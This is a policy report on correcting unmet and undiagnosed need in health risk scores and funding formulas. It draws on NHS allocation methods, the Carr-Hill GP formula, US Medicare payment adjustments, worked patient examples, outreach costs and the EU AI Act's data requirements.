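Researchers cannot tell from diagnoses alone whether a group has little disease or poor detection. If 6% of a group has a diagnosis, the true rate could be 10% with 60% of cases detected, or 7.5% with 80% detected. With a *measurement model*, researchers use outside evidence to choose between such possibilities. The model treats true disease as unknown and describes how some cases are diagnosed and others are missed.

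The simplest correction divides the recorded risk by the share of cases that doctors find. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that, among Americans with diabetes, 29% of those without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with it. A recorded risk of 5% would therefore suggest a true risk of about 7% for an uninsured person (5 ÷ 0.71) and 6% for an insured one (5 ÷ 0.84).

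In their own, more detailed model, each person has an unseen level of severity that depends on their features. A person has diabetes if their severity is above zero, but gets a diagnosis only if it passes a higher threshold. The threshold for diagnosis is higher for uninsured people than for insured people. A small random amount allows for individual differences, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The model assumes that nobody is wrongly diagnosed with diabetes.

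The researchers started from published estimates that about 14% of US adults had diabetes, then set the thresholds so that 16% of insured cases and 29% of uninsured cases would go undiagnosed.

The measurement model was tested on a US national survey that included blood tests, which were left out of its training. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for everyone, and adding insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The measurement model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people, and this was its main gain. It classified 86.2% of people correctly, only slightly more than the 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the true outcomes.

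Conditions for this test were unusually good because the estimates of undiagnosed diabetes covered the same country and nearly the same years as the test data. A health service may have only an old national figure, with no breakdown by local ethnic group. Even good figures describe whole groups, so the model raises its predicted risk for uninsured people in general without identifying which of them have diabetes.

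Mikhaeil and colleagues also used simulated data on arrests and crime to examine what happens when the outside knowledge is wrong. If they misjudged how neighbourhood policing related to offending, the model's errors again depended on where people lived. They recommend varying uncertain assumptions to see how much the predictions change. In the calculation above, if 40% of uninsured cases were undiagnosed instead of 29%, a recorded risk of 5% would imply a true risk of 8.3% instead of 7%. A service could then check whether this difference would change who gets a test.

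The correction also requires information about group or access. When the researchers removed neighbourhood from their simulated model, its errors became linked to neighbourhood again. They warn that using protected characteristics such as race in this way may conflict with US law on equal treatment.

### Inferring missed illness from tests and disease stage

Another method is to look for evidence of missed illness in the records themselves. If doctors rarely test a group, its members will have few negative tests, and many of those with a disease will be diagnosed at a late stage. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses these clues to estimate how many cases doctors have missed.

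Their method is a hidden Markov model, which describes movement between states that nobody observes directly. Here the states are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period, a person may move to the next stage but never back. They may also be tested, with a probability that depends on their stage of disease and on characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. The researchers use the observed tests to estimate how quickly the disease progresses and how often each group is tested.

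The next step is to estimate who would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as they test a well-monitored reference group. Some undiagnosed people's labels are changed from negative to positive to match, and an ordinary risk model is trained on the new labels. In the earlier example, this would ideally raise group B's score from 6% to 8%, because the group's true risk is 10% and doctors would diagnose 80% of cases. The score would still be below the true risk, but it would now be above group A's 6.4%.

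The researchers first simulated 50,000 patients, a fifth of whom belonged to an underdiagnosed group. In the simulation, doctors tested 5% of that group's early cases in each period and 10% of other people's. The researchers then divided the number of cases that would occur under equal testing by the number each model predicted, so a ratio above 1 means that the model predicted too few.

| Simulated conditions | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
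|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss some cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |

When all the assumptions held, the corrected model's predictions were nearly perfect in the underdiagnosed group. Leaving group membership out of an ordinary model barely helped, with a ratio of 1.30. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the correction removed less than half of the shortfall. In another simulation, the disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, and the corrected model predicted slightly too many cases (a ratio of 0.90).

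Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank volunteers with linked GP records. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six months by about ten. Women had 31% lower odds than men. But people who were not White had 49% higher odds than White people, and people in the most deprived fifth of areas had 11% higher odds than others. The researchers suggest doctors may have tested these groups more because of other illnesses that the model did not include.

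The correction therefore mainly raised scores for people without diabetes. For them, the ratio of expected diagnoses to predicted ones fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The researchers calculated the expected diagnoses with the same hidden Markov model that had produced the training labels, so this result shows only that the new risk score reproduced the corrected labels. Checking whether those labels were right would require testing a sample of the people the model estimated to have undiagnosed disease.

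The method relies on assumptions about how the disease behaves and how doctors find it, rather than on an outside estimate of how many cases doctors miss. It assumes that the disease gets worse over time, so it wouldn't suit an illness that comes and goes, as depression often does. It also assumes that early disease progresses at the same rate in every group. If the rates differ, faster progression in one group could look like less testing.

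The riskiest assumption for patient B is that severe symptoms bring people in, so doctors find late-stage disease equally quickly in every group. In the kidney study, the model estimated that 58% of people with late-stage disease had a test in any six-month period. If some people stay away even when they are very ill, the model will treat their long absence as evidence that they are well.

### Matching the correction to the fault

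Developers can combine these corrections, for example by choosing a better label and then using a survey to estimate how many cases it still misses. The order matters because adding ethnicity before checking the label can increase the error. Health services can also adjust area budgets for unmet need without identifying the people who have it. But to choose who gets extra care, they need to know which kind of fault they are correcting.

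| Fault | Correction most likely to help | Knowledge needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label depends on access, as cost does | Train on a label whose errors differ less between groups | What the programme is for, and how each label goes wrong | The new label may still miss undiagnosed illness |
| The label is biased and cannot be replaced, and some features mainly reflect access | Remove those features | Whether each feature rises or falls with true need | Losing real signs of illness |
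| The label is sound, but a feature is less reliable in one group | Add group, and let the feature's weight differ between groups | Evidence that the label is equally sound in each group | A biased label would lower the underserved group's scores |
| Doctors miss more cases in one group, and surveys show how many | Use a measurement model | Rates of undiagnosed illness for each group | Old or unsuitable rates give wrong scores |
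| Doctors diagnose a progressive disease later in one group | Use a hidden Markov model | How the disease progresses, and how doctors find it | Missing people who stay away even when very ill |
| A person's illness leaves almost no trace in the records | Contact people and ask about symptoms, or examine them | New information from people who seldom seek care | Those with the worst access may be the hardest to reach |

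## How have health budgets set by past use allowed for unmet need?

Long before the US audit, health economists encountered the same error in formulas that divide money between areas or insurers. England has used formulas to divide most NHS money between areas since the 1970s. The first formula used death rates to measure need. Later ones estimated need from the care people had used, so an area whose residents got little care for their level of illness could receive too little money to provide more care.

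### Separating need from supply

The method has two stages, as Barr, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation*, explain. Analysts first fit a regression to past costs:

use = constant + *b* × need + *c* × supply

Need stands for measures such as age and illness, and supply for measures such as waiting times and distance to a hospital. The analysts then predict costs again, this time giving every area the same supply:

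budget = constant + *b* × need + *c* × average supply

Each area's target share of the money is its share of the total prediction. If people in two areas are equally ill but one area is much further from a hospital, both areas get the same target, even though the more distant one used less care.

Carr-Hill, Sheldon and colleagues (1994), in *Allocating resources to health authorities*, developed a method of this kind for small areas, based on inpatient care. The method adjusts for low use only where the analysts have measured its cause. For example, measures of beds or distance would not pick up a patient who stays away because the last doctor was rude.

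### The English formula of 2002

*Allocation of Resources to English Areas*, a 2002 report by Sutton and colleagues, compared the use of hospital care in 8,414 small areas with residents' health, income and other characteristics. Gravelle, Sutton and colleagues also described the work in *Modelling supply and demand influences on the use of health care* (2003). After allowing for the supply of care, they found that poor health, low income and low education increased use. They also found that people with equal needs were getting different amounts of care depending on their ethnicity and employment, which they called "horizontal inequity".

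*The Fantasy of Fair Funding of Primary Care Trusts*, a critical account by the statistician Jane Galbraith, reports that the share of residents from minority ethnic groups had a negative coefficient in the first regressions. Areas with a larger share used less care than their other characteristics implied, so paying according to that coefficient would have cut their budgets. The researchers took it as a sign of unmet need and made two changes. They added estimates of how common certain illnesses were in each area, based on people's reports of their own health. They also moved the ethnicity variable from the need side of the regression to the supply side, where the second stage held it at the national average.

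Holding a variable constant is different from leaving it out. In an invented example, four areas have equal populations, and the cost per head in each is £500, plus £50 for each percentage point of residents who are ill, minus £4 for each percentage point who belong to a minoritised group.

| Area | Ill | Minoritised group | Past cost per head | Budget, variable left out | Budget, variable held at average |
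|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | 10% | 0% | £1,000 | £1,000 | £950 |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | £1,500 | £1,400 | £1,450 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | £1,300 | £1,400 | £1,450 |

If the analysts leave the variable out, areas 3 and 4 get equal budgets, but both get too little compared with areas 1 and 2. Sicker areas cost only £400 more on average, so the regression estimates that each point of illness costs £40. This estimate applies to every area, and it is too low because people in area 4 did not get all the care they needed.

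If they include the minoritised share as a variable, the regression can attribute area 4's low costs to it and correctly estimate the cost of illness at £50 a point. They then set the share to its average of 12.5% in every area, so the variable takes £50 off every area's prediction. Area 4 now gets £150 more per head than it used to cost, and total spending stays the same.

A similar correction for individual scores treats everyone as if they belonged to the same group, which also removes the effect of a minoritised group's extra illness. A budget formula can restore that effect by including separate measures of illness. The 2002 researchers' estimates of heart, joint and mental illness all took account of an area's ethnic make-up, so ethnicity could still affect budgets through health.

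According to Hansard, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told the House of Lords that the government's advisers, the Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA), "fully endorsed" the report and recommended new measures of need, "including unmet need variables".

Galbraith objected that a negative coefficient might reflect unmet need but might also mean that the model was wrong, and considered moving the variable to the supply side an arbitrary response to an unexpected result. The choice of the average was also arbitrary, and it partly determines the differences between areas. In the example, holding the minoritised share at zero and then scaling the budgets back to the same total would give £960 and £1,440 instead of £950 and £1,450.

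The mental health regression also left out 432 areas, about one in twenty, mostly because they had no recorded inpatient mental health care. Some of these areas may have had little mental illness, but anyone trying to allow for unmet need should look closely at areas with no recorded care.

A less obvious weakness is that the method works only if the data include the illness. Suppose 20% of area 4's residents are ill but doctors have diagnosed only 16%, and the formula measures illness by diagnoses. The predicted cost for 16% is £1,300, exactly what the area spent. The negative coefficient disappears, so the formula makes no adjustment for unmet need and area 4 gets £1,300.

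A positive coefficient can also hide unmet need. If a group's unmeasured illness adds £6 to spending for each percentage point of residents who belong to the group, and poor access reduces spending by £4, the coefficient is +£2. This looks like ordinary need, so the analysts leave it in, and the area gets a third of what it should for the extra illness.

### From areas to individual patients

Since 2014/15, the formula for general hospital care has used individual patients' records, according to NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025). The current version predicts what each person registered with a GP in April 2018 cost in 2018/19. Its variables include age, 16 ethnic groups, hospital diagnoses from the previous two years, household type and many characteristics of the person's area. Analysts could find the ethnic group of 61%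 of people and used local proportions for the rest.

The 2002 treatment of ethnicity is still used. Barr and colleagues report that some minority ethnic groups still have negative coefficients in the regression and that analysts set these to zero when predicting need, a step called "sterilisation". Analysts also still set waiting times, travel times and other supply measures to the national average.

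Individual records make the formula more precise, but they probably miss more illness than the old self-reported measures did, because the diagnoses come from hospital stays. Patient B has never been admitted, so the area receives no money for B's heart failure, only the average amount for people with B's other characteristics. When NHS England tested a count of how often each diagnosis appeared in a person's record, it capped the count at three so that it would not mainly reflect access to care. The area receives no money at all for people who have not registered with a GP, because ACRA has found no reliable data on how many there are or what they need.

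### An allowance with no agreed size

England also allocates part of the budget using a separate measure that does not depend on past use. ACRA recommended the first version in 2008 because it thought formulas based on use did too little to reduce avoidable differences in health. The Department of Health's *Resource Allocation* (2011) explains that this version set a benchmark of 70 years and compared it with each area's disability-free life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live without a limiting illness.

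ACRA could not determine from the evidence how much of the budget the measure should control, so ministers chose 10% for 2011–12. The later version uses deaths that better care or prevention might have avoided, and NHS England's *Refreshing the current CCG formula* (2016) assumed its share would remain 10%. For 2026/27 the shares are 10.2% for the main local budgets, 15% for general practice and 5% for specialised services. NHS England says these differences reflect "a judgement" about where money can do the most to address unmet need and inequality.

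An area's target can depend heavily on the chosen share. If an area has average need on the main formula but scores 50% above average on the adjustment, a share of 10.2% raises its target by about 5%, while a share of 20% would raise it by 10%.

Avoidable deaths may also be the wrong measure. In *Defining and measuring unmet need to guide healthcare funding*, a review for ACRA, Aragón Aragón, Chalkley and Goddard (2017) found no study that defined unmet need, showed that care could meet it and also offered a measure suitable for a budget formula. They point out that a high death rate may reflect dangerous roads or unhealthy habits as well as a lack of health care. Barr and colleagues go further and say there is no empirical evidence that unmet need follows the same geographical pattern as early death.

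The adjustment may still be justified as a way to reduce health inequalities. But that aim differs from giving equal access to people with equal need, and readers cannot tell from a single percentage how much of the money serves each aim.

### Can unmet need be estimated directly?

Some critics would stop basing budgets on past use altogether. A presentation published by the Rural Services Network calls the approach circular because developers choose the models that best fit past use. The main alternative is the "epidemiological approach". *Can regional resource shares be based only on prevalence data* describes how this approach divides the national budget between diseases, then gives each area a share of each disease's budget equal to its share of the cases. This is difficult because it requires a count of all cases, including undiagnosed ones.

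Barr and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. One of their corrections estimates the cost of illness using only areas that seem to direct money towards sicker residents. They ranked about 190 areas by how much more each spent on its neediest patients than on its least needy, compared with what the formula predicted. This difference ranged from £453 less than predicted to £558 more. Dropping the lowest-ranked areas and refitting the regression generally raised the estimated need of deprived places. When they dropped a quarter of the areas, some deprived groups of areas gained about 2% for hospital care and nearly 6% for mental health. But areas with the youngest populations lost on hospital care. London did too, although it had gained when they dropped only a tenth.

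This correction measures need with the formula it is meant to repair, which is an obvious weakness. The researchers reply that the formula only has to rank residents of the same area by need in roughly the right order. That seems reasonable for people with different amounts of recorded illness, but the formula would rank patient B wrongly.

Another correction estimates how many people have an undiagnosed disease, using deaths from the disease among people who had no earlier diagnosis. As with individual risk scores, the formula would divide the amount for each diagnosed case by the share of cases that doctors find. If doctors had found 80% of diabetes cases, £500 for each diagnosed case would become £625. This assumes that an undiagnosed case would cost as much to treat as a diagnosed one.

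The estimates depended heavily on the method. In areas with the youngest populations, estimates from deaths put the undiagnosed share of diabetes at 20% in the least deprived places and 24% in the most deprived. National health surveys with blood tests put it at 24% in the least deprived and 20% in the most deprived. Across 11 diseases, the estimates from deaths would have moved money away from the most deprived areas. Barr and colleagues concluded that this correction was not ready to use and recommended keeping a separate adjustment for health inequalities.

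They also estimated how such changes would affect death rates. An extra 1% of spending appeared to reduce deaths by 0.83% on average, with the largest effect in areas of middling deprivation. On these figures, correcting for undiagnosed disease would reduce deaths overall but widen the gap between rich and poor areas. The correction based on better-performing areas would narrow the gap but increase deaths overall. These estimates are uncertain and come from a statistical comparison of areas, not a trial, but they show that a more accurate measure of need could make health less equal.

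The researchers recommended using the better-performing areas in the 2025/26 budgets. The NHS had not done this by 2026/27, when the hospital formula still used weights estimated for 2022/23. ACRA has set up a group to consider the proposals. Most of this work concerns age and deprivation, so the main allowance for minoritised ethnic groups is still the 2002 one.

### The Carr-Hill review

An allowance for unmet need in an area's budget may not reach individual GP practices, because the NHS pays them by a different formula. The formula that sets each area's budget for general practice includes deprivation and the 15% adjustment for unmet need and inequality. Practices are paid mainly through the Carr-Hill formula, which dates from 2004. It accounted for about three-fifths of payments to practices in 2024/25, according to the Health Foundation's *General practice funding in England*.

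Policy@Manchester (2026) explains that its estimates of workload came from under 5% of practices and measured the time staff spent with patients in appointments. They accounted for age, gender, recent registration and whether the appointment was at home or in a nursing home, but not for how ill the patients were. If people in one area struggled to get appointments, the practice recorded less work for them.

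Researchers have proposed new weights for the Carr-Hill GP formula that include illness and deprivation and adjust for practice capacity and unmet need. Pulse's *Carr-Hill GP formula should be updated to reflect morbidity and deprivation* reports that, with the researchers' proposed increase in funding, practices would receive £99.75 per patient in the least deprived tenth of areas and £108.18 in the most deprived tenth, about 8% more.

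The government announced a six-month review of the formula in October 2025. According to Pulse's *Further details of GP funding review remit revealed*, it asked the National Institute for Health and Care Research for an overall recommendation, which could include abandoning the existing approach. In March 2026, the health minister Stephen Kinnock said that the first phase should end that month, and that any new formula would need further modelling, a ministerial decision and consultation with the doctors' union (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). When the department was asked in April when the review would finish, it said only that it was preparing a reply (Parallel Parliament, *General Practitioners*, 2026). It is unclear whether ministers have since chosen a replacement.

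### Payments to insurers and doctors in the United States

In the United States, Medicare uses similar regressions to set how much it pays private insurers for each member. They predict a person's spending from age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts. When people with a diagnosis go without care, the amount added for that diagnosis is also lower.

Bergquist and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, proposed changing the spending data before fitting the regression. They reasoned that payments and spending influence each other. An insurer that is paid too little for a group has a reason to give it less care, and the resulting low spending then sets the next payment. They tested the idea on Medicare data for people with chronic illnesses and for people in lower-income areas.

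In a simple example, patients with the same diagnosis cost $8,000 a year in richer areas and $6,000 in poorer ones, and policymakers judge that both groups need the same care. Analysts raise the poorer patients' figures to $8,000. If the groups are equal in size, they then multiply every figure by seven eighths to keep the total unchanged. A regression on the adjusted data predicts $7,000 for everyone. The adjustment changes the predictions only if the formula includes a variable that distinguishes the two kinds of area. Without one, the formula would have predicted $7,000 for everyone from the original data.

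Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, left the data alone and changed the regression. An ordinary regression can fit well overall and still predict too little for a particular group. They added a condition, strict in some versions and looser in others:

average predicted spending in the group = average actual spending in the group

One study tested revised payment formulas on commercial insurance claims, where existing formulas paid too little for people with mental illness or addiction. Some versions nearly eliminated the shortfall, improving one measure of fairness by 98%, while overall fit fell by only about 4%.

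This condition corrects underpayment to insurers. They were already spending more on these patients than the formula paid, so matching actual spending was the right goal. But if the members of a group need $8,000 of care on average and get $6,000, the same condition would set their average prediction at $6,000. To allow for unmet need, someone would have to replace actual spending with a higher target, which the regression cannot provide.

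Medicare chose a fixed adjustment for disadvantage in ACO REACH, a programme for groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the cost of their patients' care. Each group has a spending target, based partly on past spending, and can gain money by staying below it. In 2023, Medicare began raising the target by $30 a month for each patient in the most disadvantaged tenth and lowering it by $6 a month for each patient in the least disadvantaged half. It measured disadvantage by the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood and whether the patient was also on Medicaid. The total increase equals the total reduction because the second set of patients is five times as large.

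The adjustment added $30 a month, or $360 a year. At the hospital in the care-management audit, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. The two figures describe different groups, but the adjustment seems small compared with the differences in care it was meant to address. The programme was designed to end on 31 December 2026, and Medicare has announced a successor, LEAD, to start in 2027.

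### Getting the money to the people who were missed

A larger budget or spending target lets an organisation provide more care but does not require it to direct that care to underserved patients. An English area can spend its allowance on shorter waits for people who already use the hospital. Barr and colleagues accept this, and say that how an area divides its money among residents is outside the scope of a national formula. They note that an area can have no unmet need in total even when some residents go without care, because others get more than they need.

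Actual budgets also move towards their formula targets over several years, to avoid sudden losses in other areas, so an area below its target may wait some time for the full amount.

Aragón Aragón and colleagues distinguish between two causes of unmet need. One is a shortage of clinics or staff, which more money can help directly. The other is that people do not know they are ill or are reluctant to seek care. In that case, extra clinics may go underused unless somebody also spends money on reaching those people. Galbraith would rather fund public health programmes openly for that purpose than hope that unequal budgets will achieve it.

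The allowance still has a practical argument in its favour. Outreach costs money, and so does treating the additional people who come forward when it works. An area whose budget reflects only past use would have to pay for these new patients by cutting care for existing ones, which gives it a reason not to look for them.

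## How should a risk score be read?

Suppose a GP's screen shows that a patient has a 12% risk of an emergency admission in the next year. This means that about 12 in 100 people with similar records had an emergency admission in the year covered by the model's training data. The figure depends on what the record contains and on how easily people could get care at the time, and it does not measure how much care the patient needs.

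Two patients with the same score can therefore need quite different responses. In the first three examples below, a practice offers extra care to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%.

### A low score with few contacts

Patient B, whose only contact last year was a vaccination, has a score of 3%. Suppose 1,000 people of B's age have records like this. Of these, 950 are healthy and each have a 2% chance of an emergency admission, while 50 have undiagnosed heart failure and each have a 22% chance. About 30 of the 1,000 will have an emergency admission, so 3% is the right average for the group. But B is one of the 50, so 3% is far too low for B, who would qualify for extra care if the practice knew about the heart failure.

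A clinician should read this score as a sign of missing information rather than of low risk. They should check when somebody last examined B or asked about symptoms. If that was years ago, the practice should contact B.

### A low score with a full record

Patient C also scores 3%. C has seen a GP nine times in two years, mostly about mild asthma, and has had normal blood pressure, blood tests and heart tracings. Few people with results like these have undiagnosed heart failure, so C's own risk is probably close to 3%.

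C's record is informative more because of the test results than the number of visits. In the English breathlessness study, South Asian patients saw GPs more often than White patients but received fewer diagnoses. If C had seen a GP nine times about the same unexplained breathlessness, that would be a reason to investigate further, whatever the score.

A low risk of emergency admission also doesn't mean that C needs little care. C could be waiting in pain for a hip replacement or have untreated depression, and neither is likely to lead to an emergency admission this year.

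### A high score after emergency visits

Patient D scores 35% after four A&E visits and two emergency admissions for asthma in a year. Severe asthma can cause this many emergencies even with good care. So can moderate asthma in someone who works nights, misses daytime reviews and keeps running out of inhalers. The score could be the same in both cases, but the patient with severe asthma may need a specialist, while the night worker may need an evening appointment and a reliable repeat prescription. To find out which applies to D, the clinician has to ask what happened before each visit.

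D's risk may also fall without any help, because services often notice people during an unusually bad spell. The Health Economics Unit lists this as a weakness of simple rules, such as selecting everyone with a certain number of admissions, and considers predictive models less prone to it. A practice that compared D's visits before and after a programme could still credit the programme with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

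### Equal scores in different groups

Patients E and F belong to different ethnic groups and have equal scores from a tool that predicts cost. One place is left on the programme. F's group has poorer access to care, so F may well be more ill than E. In the US audit, Black patients at the programme's threshold had on average one more chronic condition than White patients.

But these are averages. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group, a random patient from the sicker group will have more conditions than one from the other group only about 61% of the time. Choosing F because of ethnicity alone would often be a mistake. A nurse could instead compare the two patients' current symptoms, blood pressure and ability to manage at home. If the tool predicted emergency admissions instead of cost, E's score might be the one that was too low.

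### Questions to ask about the tool

A clinician can look up the patient's record but has to put other questions to the supplier or the commissioner, the body that plans and pays for the service.

| Question | Who should know | Answer that calls for caution |
|---|---|---|
| What recorded outcome does the model predict? | Supplier | "Risk" or "need", with no outcome named, or total cost |
| Which features measure past use of care? | Supplier | Most of the influential ones |
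| How much information lies behind this patient's score? | Practice | No examination or test for years |
| What did analysts check the scores against in each group? | Supplier and commissioner | Only the outcome that the model predicts |
| What happens to people below the threshold? | Commissioner | Nothing, unless they ask for help |

Commissioners should ask these questions before they buy a tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Access denied?* (2023) found that buyers and developers of digital health services often did not define success in reducing inequalities beforehand or monitor the effects afterwards. It recommends doing both, and asking what the data leave out that might affect access to a service.

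An ethnic group's share of the places can look high even when many of its sickest members miss out, as it did in the US audit, so a commissioner who monitors only that share could overlook the problem.

### Why a ranked list needs a second way in

NHS England's *Population health management* divides risk stratification into three stages. Staff decide which kind of patient they want to help, search the records for people who fit, and then assess each person they find, generally using information that is not in the records. During the assessment, staff can remove anyone the search wrongly included, but they cannot add patient B, because they only assess people the search has found.

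A service that helps only the people with the highest risk scores will miss most of those who go on to have an emergency admission. The Health Economics Unit illustrates the accuracy of the Cheshire model with an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 62 of whom will have an emergency admission. Of the 62 people with the highest Cheshire scores, 17 are admitted, compared with 14 for an older Welsh model. The other 45 admissions under the Cheshire model come from the 938 people with lower scores. The scores are still useful, because about 27% of the highest-scoring group are admitted, compared with 5% of everyone else.

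Lowering the threshold would include more of them, but would probably still leave out patient B, whose record looks like a healthy person's. The service needs a way to find B that does not depend on the score.

One such route is referral, in which a pharmacist, social worker, relative or the patient asks for an assessment. It is cheap, but it favours people who know about the service and feel able to ask. If referral were the only other route, it could widen the gap between groups.

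Outreach suits patient B better. A practice can use its records to list everyone who has had no contact for two years, then call or visit them to ask about symptoms and everyday tasks. The list omits people who have never registered with a GP, so staff also need to work with hostels, places of worship and community groups.

Screening offers the same test to everyone of a certain age or in a certain area, whatever their record shows. It makes sense only for conditions with a suitable test and an accepted treatment, and only if there are enough staff to treat the people it finds.

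Frailty, a loss of physical reserve that makes older people vulnerable to sudden decline, shows how much work it could take to find people whom a records search misses. In its *Proactive frailty care resources* (2025), North East and North Cumbria ICB estimates that a search of GP records will identify about 80% of the frailty predicted for a practice, and asks practices to look for the remaining 20% among other high-risk groups. The National Audit Office's *Primary and community healthcare support for people living with frailty* (2025) reports that GPs assessed 1.9 million patients for frailty in 2024–25, or 17% of those aged 65 or over. Assessing everyone of that age would mean about 11 million assessments, so outreach to people with little recent contact is probably more realistic.

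### Evidence from trials and local programmes

The best trial evidence described by the Health Economics Unit comes from a trial of PRISM, a risk score that helps GPs identify high-risk patients. The trial covered 32 practices with about 230,000 patients. The practices started using PRISM at different times, in random order, so researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. Emergency admissions, A&E visits and total costs went up, even though staff received training and support.

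One possible reason is that identifying high-risk patients does not help much if there is nothing to offer them. The Health Foundation says that GPs using such tools often already knew who their high-risk patients were, but lacked the community services to keep them out of hospital. Outreach would have the same problem if it found people whom nobody had time to treat.

The closest example of a wider search is from Mid and South Essex. A case study in NHS England's *Best practice guide for NHS frailty pathways* describes how GPs, hospitals, community teams and other services there began recording frailty on the same scale, with a practitioner confirming each score. They also used linked records to look for people at risk. In under two years, more than 20,000 additional people received a confirmed score. NHS England also reports that the rate of falls halved and that unplanned admissions from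 care homes fell by 55%.

These are large improvements, but the case study has no comparison group and gives no results by ethnic group, and several other changes to frailty care happened at the same time. Staff in any of these services could identify a frail person, which should help people who see a hospital team but rarely a GP, though it would do less for people who avoid all of these services.

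In the Oakland trial, about half of the men recruited outside clinics came for the health check, so recruiting this way can get many people to attend. But the trial compared doctors and did not test different ways of finding patients.

None of these studies tests whether a programme does more good when it keeps some places for people with low scores and sparse records. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning practices to fill every place by score or to fill a tenth of them through outreach, then comparing the health of all their registered patients.

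### Would a second route cost too much?

A score is supposed to save staff time, and looking for people it missed uses some of that time up. An example from the Health Economics Unit helps to show how much is at stake. A practice gives extra care to the 100 patients with the highest scores, 36 of whom would otherwise have an emergency admission. The care prevents one admission for every 18 of these 36 patients, so it prevents two. If an admission costs £2,000, the practice breaks even by spending £40 per patient:

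maximum spending per patient = cost of an admission × share who would be admitted ÷ number treated to prevent one admission

Suppose the practice keeps ten of the 100 places for people it finds in other ways. The ten patients who lose their places have the lowest scores of the 100, so they should be no more likely than the others to need an emergency admission. On average, the practice therefore gives up at most 0.2 prevented admissions, worth £400.

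Finding people to fill the ten places costs another £400 if staff make 100 ten-minute calls at £24 an hour. If the calls find ten people who need the programme, that is £40 per person, which uses up the whole break-even amount before anyone has received care.

Outreach may therefore fail if it is judged only by savings from prevented admissions, although it could do better if untreated people have more to gain. The PRISM trial suggests that selecting people by risk score can also fail by this measure. A service willing to spend money to improve health should judge both approaches by how much they improve it.

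### Would people make worse decisions without the score?

If staff learn to distrust a score, they may go back to choosing patients by instinct. The Health Economics Unit considers clinical judgement less accurate than prediction across a population and more open to cognitive bias. Relying on doctors to correct a score is also risky, because in the US audit their decisions left most of the algorithm's error in place.

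A second route to assessment can also follow rules. For example, a practice might call every patient over 65 who has had no contact for two years, ask each the same questions and offer an assessment to anyone who gives certain answers. Staff would not have to guess which patients the score had missed, and analysts could check which patients each route reached and what happened to them.

Clinicians' judgement is probably more useful later, when they talk to a patient and decide what might help. The Health Economics Unit says clinicians can identify people likely to benefit from treatment, which risk models do poorly. It also cites evidence that the people at highest risk and those most likely to benefit can be quite different groups.

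Staff can start looking before they have a perfect score. The Richmond Group of Charities advises local leaders to begin with the best data they have, from all sources, instead of waiting for perfect datasets and risk tools (*TRG Neighbourhood Health Report 2026*, 2026).

### What NHS guidance says about unmet need

NHS England's short guidance on risk stratification, last edited in May 2026, covers data sources and legal approval but not unmet need. It acknowledges that some patients will have their data analysed but will not be offered care as a result. For that reason, boards need special approval to use confidential records for risk stratification without asking each patient. Patient B's record can therefore help train and run a system that never leads to an offer of care for B.

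NHS England's *Proactive care*, which is about people with frailty, comes closest to recognising the problem. It warns that records may be incomplete for groups affected by health inequalities and that outreach "will likely be required". But the first sign it suggests for prioritising patients is frequent use of primary or unplanned care. Some other signs, such as living alone or a recent bereavement, depend less on past use of care, but somebody still has to record them.

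NHS England's *Strategic commissioning framework* requires boards to stratify their populations by "complexity and forecasted resource". It also requires them to identify underserved communities and find out how ethnic minority groups get access to care. It does not explain that a forecast of resource use may rank those communities too low. NHS England plans to provide national stratification tools by March 2027 and expects every board to adopt them. A biased label in such a tool would affect the whole country, but NHS England could also correct it for every board at once.

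In its neighbourhood health guidelines, NHS England asks boards to add other evidence about groups that may be under-represented in NHS data, such as people with a learning disability. This helps when people are missing from the data. It could also help with unmet need if boards use the evidence to find out what care people go without, but adding more members of a group to the dataset would not correct the label.

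The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *How can commissioning support anti-racism?* warns that poor recording of ethnicity could lead services to repeat existing inequities as they rely more on data. Better recording would let analysts compare groups, but they would still need a sound measure of illness.

Targets may also discourage areas from looking for unmet need. The UK government wants to cut emergency admissions and hospital bed days among people who are frail, housebound or in care homes by 10% by March 2029. If areas count total admissions among people with recorded frailty, each newly identified person can only add to the total. Counting admissions per person would avoid this.

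### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data behind AI systems classed as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how.

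The Act touches on label choice because developers must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A developer who used cost to find ill patients would have to state the assumption that cost reflects illness. But the Act does not specifically require developers to test whether it does so equally well in each group.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment also gives organisations a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to check a model by ethnic group, though the results would still be misleading if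 the label used for the check were biased.

The Act applies to suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A British company may therefore have to comply for its EU customers, even though the Act does not govern the NHS's use of the same product in England.

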